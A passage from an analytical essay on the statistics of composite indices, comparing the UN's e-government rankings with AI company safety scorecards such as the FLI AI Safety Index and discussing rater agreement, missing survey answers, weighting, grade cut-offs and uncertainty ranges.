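Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The two researchers' kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If they had each found 50 features on a better portal and again disagreed on 20 questions, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.6. A fixed threshold such as the UN's 20 percent gives the same result in both cases, so it allows the weakest agreement beyond chance in assessments of countries with the fewest services online, where missing a handful of features matters most.

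Letter grades need an agreement statistic that counts B versus C as a smaller disagreement than B versus F. Weighted kappa does this for two scorers, and Krippendorff's alpha does it for any number, even if some of them skip some domains.

The UN, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI all publish their results without a figure for how closely their scorers agreed. UN DESA's software must have calculated the raw disagreement for every pair of researchers, so publishing a summary would take very little work. Stelling and colleagues revised their scores until disagreements were "minimal". But their reviewers started from somebody else's scores, and people tend to stay close to a starting number, so even a high rate of agreement would have been weak evidence. SaferAI does publish its full reasoning, so anyone with enough patience can rescore the frameworks and calculate a kappa.

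Outsiders can't do that for the AI Safety Index while the individual grades are confidential. An average of C may come from reviewers who all gave a C, or from a panel split between A and F. The difference matters most when companies' scores are close. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished 0.01 points apart in July. If four people graded a domain and one of them raised a company from C to C+ (0.3 points), the company's overall score would rise by 0.0125, which could have reversed the order. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers, so readers would know which results the panel agreed on.

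### When a company does not answer

The institute's survey covers subjects that companies publish little about, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. The latest version also covers whether outside testers have financial or governance ties to the company. Answering is voluntary, and the companies that answer keep changing.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
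| December 2025 | Five companies, including xAI | Three companies |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported the December total, which the institute's own announcement, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called "a win for transparency". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named the four companies that did not respond in 2026. One of them, xAI, had answered the previous surveys.

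In July 2025, answering the Future of Life Institute's questions made no obvious difference to a company's ranking. Anthropic came first with 2.64 points without answering, while Zhipu AI answered and failed with 0.62, according to the institute's results page. The three companies that answered came second, fourth and sixth out of seven. A year later, the five that answered ranked above the four that didn't.

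A company with more to show has more reason to answer the survey, so companies that answer would probably get higher grades even if the panel ignored their responses. The pattern therefore doesn't show that declining to answer lowers a grade. xAI's results don't settle the question either. Its grade for information sharing fell from C in December to D in July, after it had stopped answering, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Z.ai's grade in the same domain also fell, from C- to D, even though it did answer in July.

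Whether the index counts a missing answer as a missing practice depends partly on the indicator. Responding to the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that ignores it can lose credit directly. On other subjects, a missing answer leaves a gap in the grading sheet, and each reviewer decides how to interpret it, as happened with the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek and Mistral. Failing to respond may therefore lower a company's grades twice or only once, depending on the reviewer.

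Scoring "not found" as "absent" is easier to justify in the UN's e-government rankings than in AI safety scorecards. If a trained researcher who reads the language can't find a service on a government portal, most citizens won't find it either, and the service has failed at its purpose. But an AI company's protection against model theft can work well even if no outsider has heard of it.

SaferAI also gives a zero when a framework doesn't mention something. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents, but they chose criteria that they think companies ought to document publicly. The rule suits them because they are rating the document. It also suits the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since a company that discloses nothing about a subject is not transparent about it. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment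 of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the index team dealt with refusals by writing the reports for six others, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

A scorecard of safety practices could give each company's score as a range, to show how much depends on missing information. Suppose there are ten indicators, and the evidence shows that a company meets four and fails two, with nothing known about the other four. Counting the unknowns as failures gives 40 percent, and counting them as passes gives 80. The scorecard would publish "40 to 80," and the company could narrow the range by answering questions. Many ranges will overlap, so the scorecard may no longer produce a clean ranking, but evidence this thin probably doesn't justify one.

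### What the law adds

The UN relies on governments to answer its questionnaire voluntarily. AI scorecards have begun to get some of their evidence from legally required disclosures, which companies cannot refuse as easily as a survey.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies check the companies' claims. According to the report, California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

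The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that from January 2027 developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

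Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The regulator can then examine the framework, but an outside scorer may see only that the developer has signed.

Much of the new evidence has this limitation. Scorers can use an incident report to a state agency only if the agency publishes it, or at least publishes totals by company. Public frameworks are more helpful, though they will have to decide which document to score. In December 2025 Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its existing safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

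The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that Chinese companies must file their algorithms with regulators and complete security assessments before release, and that this may partly explain why they make few voluntary commitments. A scorer who counts only published policies could miss these filings and assessments. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so even full access to the filings might reveal little about how a company prepares for them. The institute also gave reviewers summaries of the American and European rules, as background rather than as a grading standard.

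The Illinois audits are the most promising addition. Without them, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell a company that has good practices but documents them thinly from one that has impressive documents but follows them poorly. An auditor with access to internal records could tell the difference. The audits' value to scorecards will depend on how much of the auditors' findings becomes public, so a scorer who wants to use the findings in 2028 should ask now for them to be published.

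## Weighting and combining the scores

After the scorers finish, the compiler has to combine their answers into one number. The compiler decides how much each answer counts and whether a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. Either decision can move a country or company up or down the table without any new evidence.

### How the UN calculates the EGDI

The raw figures come in different units, such as years of schooling, phone subscriptions per 100 people and points on a questionnaire. UN DESA first converts each of them into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a country lies above or below the average:

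$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the country's figure, $\mu$ is the average for all countries, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures are spread. If the average is 9 years of schooling and the standard deviation is 3, a country with 12 years has a z-score of 1.

For the Online Services Index, UN DESA adds up a country's points in five groups of questions, converts each total into a z-score, and combines the five with fixed weights:

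$$C = 0.45\,z_{\text{services}} + 0.35\,z_{\text{participation}} + 0.10\,z_{\text{institutions}} + 0.05\,z_{\text{content}} + 0.05\,z_{\text{technology}}$$

(The formula in the 2024 technical appendix includes the content term twice. This is presumably a misprint, since the weights would then add up to 105 percent.)

According to the United Nations, these weights reflect each group's share of the questions in the 2022 questionnaire, and UN DESA kept them in 2024 so that the two editions would be comparable. Services count nine times as much as technology because there were about nine times as many questions about them. The appendix contains no argument that services are nine times as important.

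The other two indices are plain averages of z-scores. Telecommunications has four parts: internet users, mobile subscriptions, mobile broadband subscriptions and affordability. UN DESA caps both kinds of subscription at 120 per 100 people, so subscriptions above that level don't raise a country's score. Human capital has five parts: the four education statistics and the e-government literacy score.

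UN DESA then rescales each of the three composites to run from 0 to 1:

$$I = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}$$

The country with the highest composite gets 1 and the country with the lowest gets 0. The last step is a simple average:

$$\text{EGDI} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{OSI} + \text{telecommunications} + \text{human capital})$$

Multiplying the weights through gives each part's share of the final score, at least on paper.

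| Part | Share of its index | Share of the EGDI |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 45% | 15.0% |
| Participation | 35% | 11.7% |
| Institutions | 10% | 3.3% |
| Content | 5% | 1.7% |
| Technology | 5% | 1.7% |
| Each of four telecommunications figures | 25% | 8.3% |
| Each of five human capital figures | 20% | 6.7% |

Online participation, which includes consultations on draft policies, counts for nearly twice as much as adult literacy. Few people would have chosen that ratio directly. The ratio results from the number of questions in one index and the number of statistics in another.

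The rescaling also makes every zero relative. In 2024 Eritrea scored 0 for online services, the Central African Republic for telecommunications and Somalia for human capital. Somalia's zero means that its human capital composite was the lowest of the 193 countries, not that nobody there can read.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

UN DESA converts the EGDI's three components to z-scores, then rescales each one before averaging them. The rescaling cancels the standardisation, so the z-scores do not make "equal weights" mean "equal importance", as the United Nations says they do. They would if UN DESA averaged them directly, because they would keep the component with the widest spread from dominating the average.

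For example, suppose three countries have raw scores of 10, 20 and 60. Rescaling these directly gives 0, 0.2 and 1. Their z-scores are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and rescaling those also gives 0, 0.2 and 1. Each component ends up with the same range, but the countries can still be close together on one component and far apart on another.

The 2024 scores of 52 African countries have a standard deviation of about 0.27 for telecommunications, 0.20 for online services and 0.17 for human capital. A typical gap in telecommunications therefore moved two of these countries' EGDI scores about 60 percent further apart than a typical gap in human capital did. The proportions probably differ worldwide, but nothing in the formula makes the three spreads equal.

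The z-scores are useful one level down, where UN DESA combines them before rescaling. To get the same benefit at the top level, it could average the three z-scores and rescale only the result. Publishing the standard deviation of each component would be even easier, and would let readers see which one affects the ranking most.

### Libya, Rwanda and South Korea

Statisticians call it compensation when an average lets a high score make up for a low one. (UN DESA uses the word in an unrelated sense for questionnaire answers.) Three African countries that finished close together in 2024 show how large the effect can be.

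| Country | Rank | Online services | Telecommunications | Human capital | EGDI | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 118 | 0.8207 | 0.3724 | 0.5467 | 0.5799 | 0.55 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 124 | 0.5219 | 0.6693 | 0.4848 | 0.5587 | 0.55 |
| Libya | 125 | 0.0808 | 0.9639 | 0.5951 | 0.5466 | 0.36 |

Libya had the highest telecommunications score in Africa but almost no government services online. The United Nations still placed it in the "high" group, which starts at an overall score of 0.50. Libya would have stayed in that group even with an online services score of zero, because its other two scores contribute 0.52 to the overall score. A country can therefore be rated as highly developed in e-government even if its online services are as poor as any in the world.

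A geometric mean makes it harder for high scores to make up for a low one. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so one very low score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. Libya falls to 0.36, well into the "middle" group, while Rwanda loses only 0.03. Côte d'Ivoire, whose scores are the most even, moves just ahead of Rwanda.

The geometric mean would need some changes before it could replace the ordinary average, though. It is never higher than the ordinary average, so some countries would drop a group just because UN DESA set its group boundaries for a different formula. It also gives a total of zero to any country that scores zero on one component. Somalia, Eritrea and the Central African Republic would all score 0 overall, although each one's zero only means that it came last in that component. A compiler using a geometric mean should first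 define zero as something absolute, such as having no services online.

Compensation also helped decide first place in 2026. EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026) reports that South Korea rose from fourth to first overall while its online services rank fell from first to fourth. The country rose from 17th to 11th in human capital and from sixth to fifth in telecommunications.

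South Korea's fall in online services was smaller than it sounds. Aquaro (2026), the head of UN DESA's digital government branch, gives its score as 0.9966 out of 1 in *Korea’s digital government leadership comes with global responsibility*. As the top scorer in 2024, South Korea must have had exactly 1, so it lost 0.0034, which lowered its EGDI by 0.0011. Its overall lead over Denmark was almost as small, at 0.9794 to 0.9777, according to 곽 (2026) in *UN 전자정부 평가 12년 만에 세계 1위 탈환⋯온라인서비스는 하락*.

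UN DESA had also added an indicator to the telecommunications index, according to 곽. The new indicator, called e-government infrastructure, covers digital identity checks and data sharing between agencies. South Korea has invested heavily in both, so the change may have helped it. South Korea led Denmark by only 0.0017, so almost any different decision about indicators or weights could have put Denmark first. The ranking is good evidence that both countries are near the top, but very weak evidence of which is better.

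### Letting the data choose the weights

Weighting the three components equally is a convention, and several researchers have tried to replace it with weights calculated from the data. *E-Government readiness index* (Ayanso, Chatterjee and Cho, 2011) used principal component analysis, which combines many correlated measurements into a few new variables that keep most of the variation between countries. Each indicator's coefficient in these variables became its weight. The analysis produced four alternative indices to compare with the UN's ranking, and statistical grounds for keeping or dropping indicators.

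A year later Whitmore argued that the UN's weights had no empirical or theoretical basis, and used factor analysis, a related technique, to select and weight some of the indicators. More recently, Osman and Zablith derived weights from Shannon entropy, a measure of how unevenly the scores are distributed, and combined them with two other ranking methods.

These techniques remove the compiler's discretion, but the weights they produce have little to do with how important each indicator is. Principal component analysis favours indicators that rise and fall together. Phone and broadband subscriptions may both get high weights simply because rich countries have more of each. Entropy weighting generally favours the indicators on which countries differ most. Applied to AI companies, it would give almost no weight to a precaution that every company neglects, though a safety scorecard should draw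 attention to such a gap. Nine companies are also far too few to estimate the relationships among 37 indicators.

Ravanos and Karagiannis (2020), in *Tricks with the BoD model*, tried something different on the 2016 EGDI. "BoD" stands for "benefit of the doubt", a method that gives each country the weights that flatter it most. For country $k$, with score $y_{kj}$ on component $j$, it solves:

$$\max_{u \geq 0} \sum_j u_j\, y_{kj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j u_j\, y_{hj} \leq 1 \ \text{ for every country } h$$

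The condition means that no country can score more than 1 under the weights country $k$ has chosen. A country that still scores badly under its own weights can't attribute the low score to the weighting.

The average score rose from 0.492 to 0.666, and 189 of the 193 countries changed rank. The average shift was about 14 places, and 19 countries moved by more than 30. Monaco rose from 31st to joint first because of its telecommunications score alone. The top and bottom of the table changed less, with seven of the UN's top ten and eight of its bottom ten staying in those groups.

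The correlation between the old and new rankings was still 0.938 despite all this movement. Reporting only the correlation would lead readers to think that weights hardly matter, but they can matter a great deal for a country in the middle of the rankings.

However, the exercise probably overstates the effect of any reasonable change. About 69 percent of countries scored highest with all the weight on human capital, so the method ranked most countries' e-government by literacy and schooling. It is more useful as a stress test than as a replacement for the EGDI.

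### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute weights its six domain scores equally. Anyone can test how much this affects the results by converting the published letter grades into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F) and combining them differently. The table does this for July 2026. The third column weights each domain by its number of indicators, and the last uses only each company's lowest domain grade.

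| Company | Published score | Equal weights, from letters | By number of indicators | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.68 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.19 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.10 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.06 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.84 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.49 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.36 | F |
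| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.19 | F |

The first two columns should match because both give the domains equal weight, but every recalculated score is too low. The institute calculates with the reviewers' numerical averages and seems to round these down when it assigns letters. OpenAI's 2.28, for instance, appears as a C although a C+ is worth 2.3. A domain average of 0.65 would appear as an F, which the recalculation has to count as 0. Z.ai, with three Fs, loses 0.31 points and falls behind Alibaba Cloud. The institute could solve this by publishing the domain averages to two decimal places.

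Weighting domains by their number of indicators raises information sharing from 17 percent of the total to 27 and cuts existential safety from 17 to 11. The companies rank in the same order as they do when the letter grades are weighted equally. It is still a bad rule, for the same reason as in the OSI. The institute's two new indicators on current harms would have raised that domain's weight from 20 percent to 24 without anybody deciding that the subject had become more important.

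With so few companies, there is a simpler check that needs no weights at all. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains. The same is true of OpenAI compared with Google DeepMind, and of Google DeepMind compared with Meta. Going by the letters, then, no choice of weights can change the order of these four. (The hidden decimals allow one exception. OpenAI leads Anthropic slightly in risk assessment, although both got a C+, so an index that looked at almost nothing else would put OpenAI first.)

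Meta's fourth place is less secure, because Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both score higher on current harms. But Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta only if that domain counted for more than about 39 percent of the total, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. Companies that complain about this index's weights mostly have a weak case.

Applying the benefit-of-the-doubt method to the letter grades shows why nobody should use it to grade safety. Google DeepMind would tie for first with Anthropic and OpenAI, because it could put all its weight on risk assessment and ignore its D in existential safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would tie with Meta by putting all their weight on current harms.

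Equal weights don't give the domains equal influence here either. The companies' grades have a standard deviation of about 0.6 in existential safety and between 0.9 and 1.0 in the other five domains. Most companies fail existential safety, so it does the least to separate them.

### Minimum requirements

Averages are a strange way to judge safety when one missing precaution can be enough for a disaster. Publishing excellent documentation does not help a company stop a model that has escaped its control. Yet Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to lift its overall grade to a C+, despite its D+ for existential safety. Libya's phone networks raised its EGDI score in much the same way.

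Ravanos and Karagiannis make this objection to the UN's formula, which they say lets countries offset weaknesses that the index should expose. They propose sorting countries by "traffic lights" before ranking them. A country is green if it beats a benchmark on all three components, yellow if it beats it on one or two, and red if it beats it on none. On the 2016 data, 69 countries were green, 63 yellow and 61 red. They then rank the green countries by their weakest component relative to the benchmark, which moved Belgium from 19th in the UN's ranking to second and South Korea from third to 14th.

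A fixed line also has problems. China had a higher EGDI than Turkey, but it missed the telecommunications benchmark by 1 percent and turned yellow, while Turkey just cleared it and turned green. The benchmark was the world average, which Ravanos and Karagiannis chose because they had no convincing target. An average would be a poor line for AI companies. In existential safety, the nine letter grades average 0.4, below a D-, so Google DeepMind would pass comfortably with a D.

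The lowest-domain column is the strictest form of minimum requirement, and it leaves out most of the index. Existential safety is the lowest domain, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies, so the column repeats the grades for that domain. Six companies get an F, including both Meta and Mistral, although Meta failed only one domain and Mistral failed five. Meta could improve in every other domain without changing its result.

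A minimum is also more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a company deserves exactly a C, or 2.0, in all six domains, and the panel's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average will still be close to 2.0, but the lowest score will typically be about 1.6, a D+, because it comes from whichever domain the panel underrated most. Adding domains makes this worse. So does missing evidence, since a single gap that reviewers read as a failure can decide the whole grade.

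Outside testers can catch a danger that a company's own evaluations missed, so strength in one kind of testing partly makes up for weakness in the other. The case for averaging scores is good where safeguards overlap like this, but much weaker where they don't, as with publishing a system prompt and being able to halt a release.

For that reason, minimum requirements work better for specific practices than for whole domains. A scorecard could keep its average, which shows gradual progress well, and list beside it whether each company meets a few requirements set in advance. One could be that someone other than the company's top executives can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of executives. Another could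 be that a company evaluates the risks of internal use before using a model widely in-house, which the institute also asks of OpenAI.

Requirements like these need a "not known" result as well as pass and fail. There should also be only a few. With thirty, every company would fail several, and readers would start counting the failures, which amounts to averaging the results.

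## Giving grades and comparing editions

Most people cannot tell whether 0.7506 out of 1 is a good score, so compilers turn their totals into words, letters or ranks. This makes small differences look larger, because two countries on either side of a cut-off get different labels however close their scores are. It can also hide a change of method, since "very high" or C+ looks the same in every edition even if the compiler has changed what goes into it.

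### Cut-offs and places

An EGDI of 0.75 separates the UN's "very high" group from its "high" group. According to the United Nations' *Global Trends in E-Government* (2024), Mauritius and South Africa were the first African countries to reach the top group. In 2024, South Africa scored 0.8616, well above the threshold, while Mauritius scored 0.7506. If Mauritius had scored 0.002 less on any one of the three components, it would have stayed in the "high" group.

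The AI Safety Index has the same problem. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28 in July 2026. The table compares the scores behind the July grades with those the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+, no change |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C, no change |
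| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D-, no change |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D to F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | D to F |

OpenAI dropped a grade after losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and kept its C. Google DeepMind is now 0.01 points above a C-. xAI and DeepSeek fell much further than OpenAI, but a list of grades with arrows would show the same downward arrow for all three.

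Ranks can mislead even more. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta's score did improve, but its old score of 1.10 would still have placed it fourth in July, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just above it, both fell. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth even though its score dropped.

Headlines simplify the results further. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, covered the December edition under a headline about Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earning "some of the worst grades possible" on existential safety. All three got an F in that domain, but so did Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which the headline didn't mention.

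### How much a rank can be trusted

Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2012), in *The tyranny of international index rankings*, estimated how uncertain three well-known country rankings are. These were the UN's Human Development Index, Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties, and the World Bank's Doing Business index. They treated each indicator as a noisy signal of a quality that nobody can observe directly:

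$$x_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is country $i$'s result on indicator $j$, $f_i$ is the country's true quality, $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the indicator responds to quality, $\alpha_j$ is a baseline, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. If every indicator puts the countries in the same order, there is little noise and the ranking is firm, but if the indicators disagree, many different rankings could be right. The model also allows related indicators, such as literacy and school enrolment, to share an error, so that the same information is not counted twice.

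They then used a Bayesian simulation to generate many sets of values for the unknowns, with sets that fit the data better coming up more often. Ranking the countries in each set shows how often a country comes 10th, 20th or 50th.

In the 2009 working version of the article, Høyland and colleagues reported very wide ranges for countries' Doing Business ranks. Georgia was officially 18th, but its 95 percent range ran from 14th to 60th. Saudi Arabia was 23rd, with a range from 18th to 74th. The indicators could hardly distinguish between countries in a group of more than 100. On the Human Development Index, 31 countries had at least a 5 percent chance of belonging in the top ten, and no country had more than a 75 percent chance of belonging there.

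The re-estimated human development ranking was still almost the same as the official one, with a correlation of 0.995. So the official ranking was a good estimate, but presenting it as certain was a mistake. According to the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, the research led the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty.

This method would not suit the AI Safety Index, even with more companies. It assumes that all the indicators reflect one underlying quality, and treats disagreement between them as noise. But Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety may both be correct. Disagreement between reviewers about the same company in the same domain is a better measure of uncertainty.

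Those grades are confidential, so any range depends on assumptions. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.6, or about two grade steps. The average for a domain then has a standard error of 0.6/√4 = 0.3, and the average of six domains has a standard error of 0.3/√6, or about 0.12. A 95 percent range extends about 0.24 points either side of the score. Since both scores are uncertain, two companies need to be about 0.34 points apart before one is clearly ahead.

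| Company | Score | Range | Possible grades | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.42–2.90 | C+ to B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.04–2.52 | C to C+ | 2–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.77–2.25 | C- to C | 2–3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.08–1.56 | D to D+ | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.64–1.12 | F to D | 5–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.63–1.11 | F to D | 5–7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.41–0.89 | F to D- | 5–9 |
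| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23–0.71 | F to D- | 7–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.09–0.57 | F | 7–9 |

Anthropic and Meta keep their places, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind could swap. The bottom five companies' scores overlap so much that their order means little. By the same test, xAI and DeepSeek are the only companies whose scores clearly changed between December and July.

These results depend on the assumed 0.6. If the reviewers disagreed half as much, only two pairs would be too close to call: Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and DeepSeek and Mistral. The ranges for the lowest-scoring companies are probably too wide anyway, because reviewers who all give a company an F do not disagree. The institute could replace the assumption with the real figures in an afternoon.

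### When the formula changes

The UN warns that a country's rank can fall even if its performance hasn't worsened, because other countries may have improved more. Its score can also fall because the method changed. In 2024, the UN added an e-government literacy score to the human capital index, and the index's world average fell 7.2 percent, from 0.7001 to 0.6494. The UN attributes the fall to the new component, warns that earlier figures are "not directly comparable", and says that countries have not cut their investment in people.

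The telecommunications index, in which affordability had replaced fixed broadband, rose 19.9 percent on average, from 0.5751 to 0.6896. The United Nations credits investment in infrastructure after the pandemic, and some of the rise may well be real. But the United Nations blamed a change of formula for bad results elsewhere, so it is hard to justify ignoring this change when the results are good.

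The changes had a large effect on the overall result. The average EGDI rose by 0.0280 between 2022 and 2024. Telecommunications added 0.0382 and human capital subtracted 0.0169. Online services, the only component whose parts and weights stayed the same, added 0.0067, about a quarter of the net rise.

Libya was one of six countries that moved up from the middle group to the high group that year. The United Nations praises these countries for improving their online services, among other things, but Libya had strong phone networks and almost no online services. Without recalculating its score under the old formula, nobody can tell how much of its rise came from the switch to affordability.

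The average EGDI would be a poor measure of progress even if the formula never changed. UN DESA's z-scores average zero in every edition, so after rescaling, the world average of a component is always:

$$\bar{I} = \frac{-C_{\min}}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}$$

The average score depends only on how far the highest and lowest countries lie from the middle. If every government gained ten points in each group of questions about online services, no country's score would change. The average can rise because typical countries are catching up with the leader or because the lowest country has fallen further behind.

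The 0.75 line is therefore relative too. The "very high" group grew from 25 countries in 2014 to 76 in 2024, which the United Nations presents as evidence of significant progress. This growth mainly shows that more countries have moved close to the leaders, although governments surely offer more online than they did in 2014.

A country's score can also fall because assessors cannot access its websites. Six countries, including Afghanistan, Yemen and Belarus, fell one group in 2024. The United Nations says that conflict held back their digital development, but also that restricted access to data and portals prevented a full assessment.

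### Saturation

An unchanged indicator can lose its value too. The EU counted how many of 20 basic services each government had put online. By 2006 the average was about 18, and a government with all 20 online could not improve its score. The indicator was saturated, meaning that nearly every country scored near the top.

Codagnone and colleagues (2015), who studied the EU benchmark, call this loss of value the "analytical depreciation" of an indicator. As governments converge on whatever an indicator counts, partly by imitating one another, the indicator becomes less useful for telling them apart, even though each measurement can still be accurate.

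The EU's two newer measures may also stop being much use for ranking countries. Both were already above 84 percent in 2025, and they will be close to 100 if the EU meets its 2030 target, which would be a success for the policy.

Høyland and colleagues found an extreme case in the Freedom House data, where seven countries had the highest possible mark on every indicator. The model could not distinguish between them or estimate how good they really were.

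Most AI indicators are far from saturation, but existential safety grades cluster at the bottom of the scale. Most companies get an F, which covers every average below 0.7, so a company could go from doing nothing to making a modest start without its grade changing.

Indicators that count documents will probably saturate first. By July 2026, five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, and as more laws require one, having a framework will do little to distinguish one company from another. Judging a framework's contents, as SaferAI and the AI Safety Index do, should remain informative longer.

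### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index's companies, indicators and reviewers have changed with every edition. The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 85 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 34 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 34 |
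| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 35 |

DeepSeek joined in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. Four reviewers have served on all four panels.

The biggest break between editions came after the first. Anthropic's overall score rose from 2.13 to 2.64, and at least 0.33 of that 0.51-point rise came from one domain, where its grade went from D+ to A-. In 2024 that domain, then called "transparency and communication", covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers and a company's score on Stanford's transparency index, and companies that ignored the survey lost a grade step. In July 2025 it became "information sharing", with new indicators on system prompts, specifications of model behaviour and incident reporting. Anthropic may have become more open in those months, but readers can't tell that from the two grades.

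The lobbying indicator moved from transparency to governance in July 2025, then to information sharing in December. The Future of Life Institute considered Anthropic relatively supportive of AI safety legislation and advised OpenAI to lobby less against it, so taking lobbying out of governance should have lowered Anthropic's governance grade and raised OpenAI's. Anthropic's grade did fall from A- to B-, and OpenAI's rose from C- to C+. But the move may not fully explain these changes, because two new reviewers joined for the December edition and Anthropic answered the survey for the first time.

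The 2024 edition had an indicator for military and intelligence applications, but neither of the 2025 editions did. The July 2026 edition has one on military use again, which the Future of Life Institute describes as new.

OpenAI's grades for current harms have been D+, B, C- and C. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's models were especially easy to manipulate into breaking their rules, based on tests that the next edition replaced. Cumming attributed the drop in December 2025 largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. But the institute had again just replaced two of the domain's tests, and it did not add an indicator for incidents until the following July. The reviewers could consider incidents anyway, and probably did, but nobody can separate the effect of the incidents from that of the new tests.

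Some changes were improvements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. For the December edition it gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation and added Yi Zeng, a professor in Beijing, to the panel. DeepSeek then rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai from 0.62 to 1.12, much larger gains than any other company made. If the July 2025 method was unfair to them, part of this rise is a correction rather than progress. Both companies' scores fell again in July 2026, although reviewers still had the background and Zeng remained on the panel, so the new method can't explain all the changes in their scores.

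The comparison between December 2025 and July 2026 is the most reliable. The institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, and six of the seven July reviewers had also served in December. The indicators for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety have stayed the same since July 2025. Over that year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved in all three domains, and Anthropic improved in two and stayed level in risk assessment.

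That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' complaint in July 2026 that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. A domain grade can rise while the most important promise in the domain gets weaker, so anyone who reports a trend should check the reviewers' comments as well as the letter grades.

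### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The average score on Stanford's index of how much AI developers disclose rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

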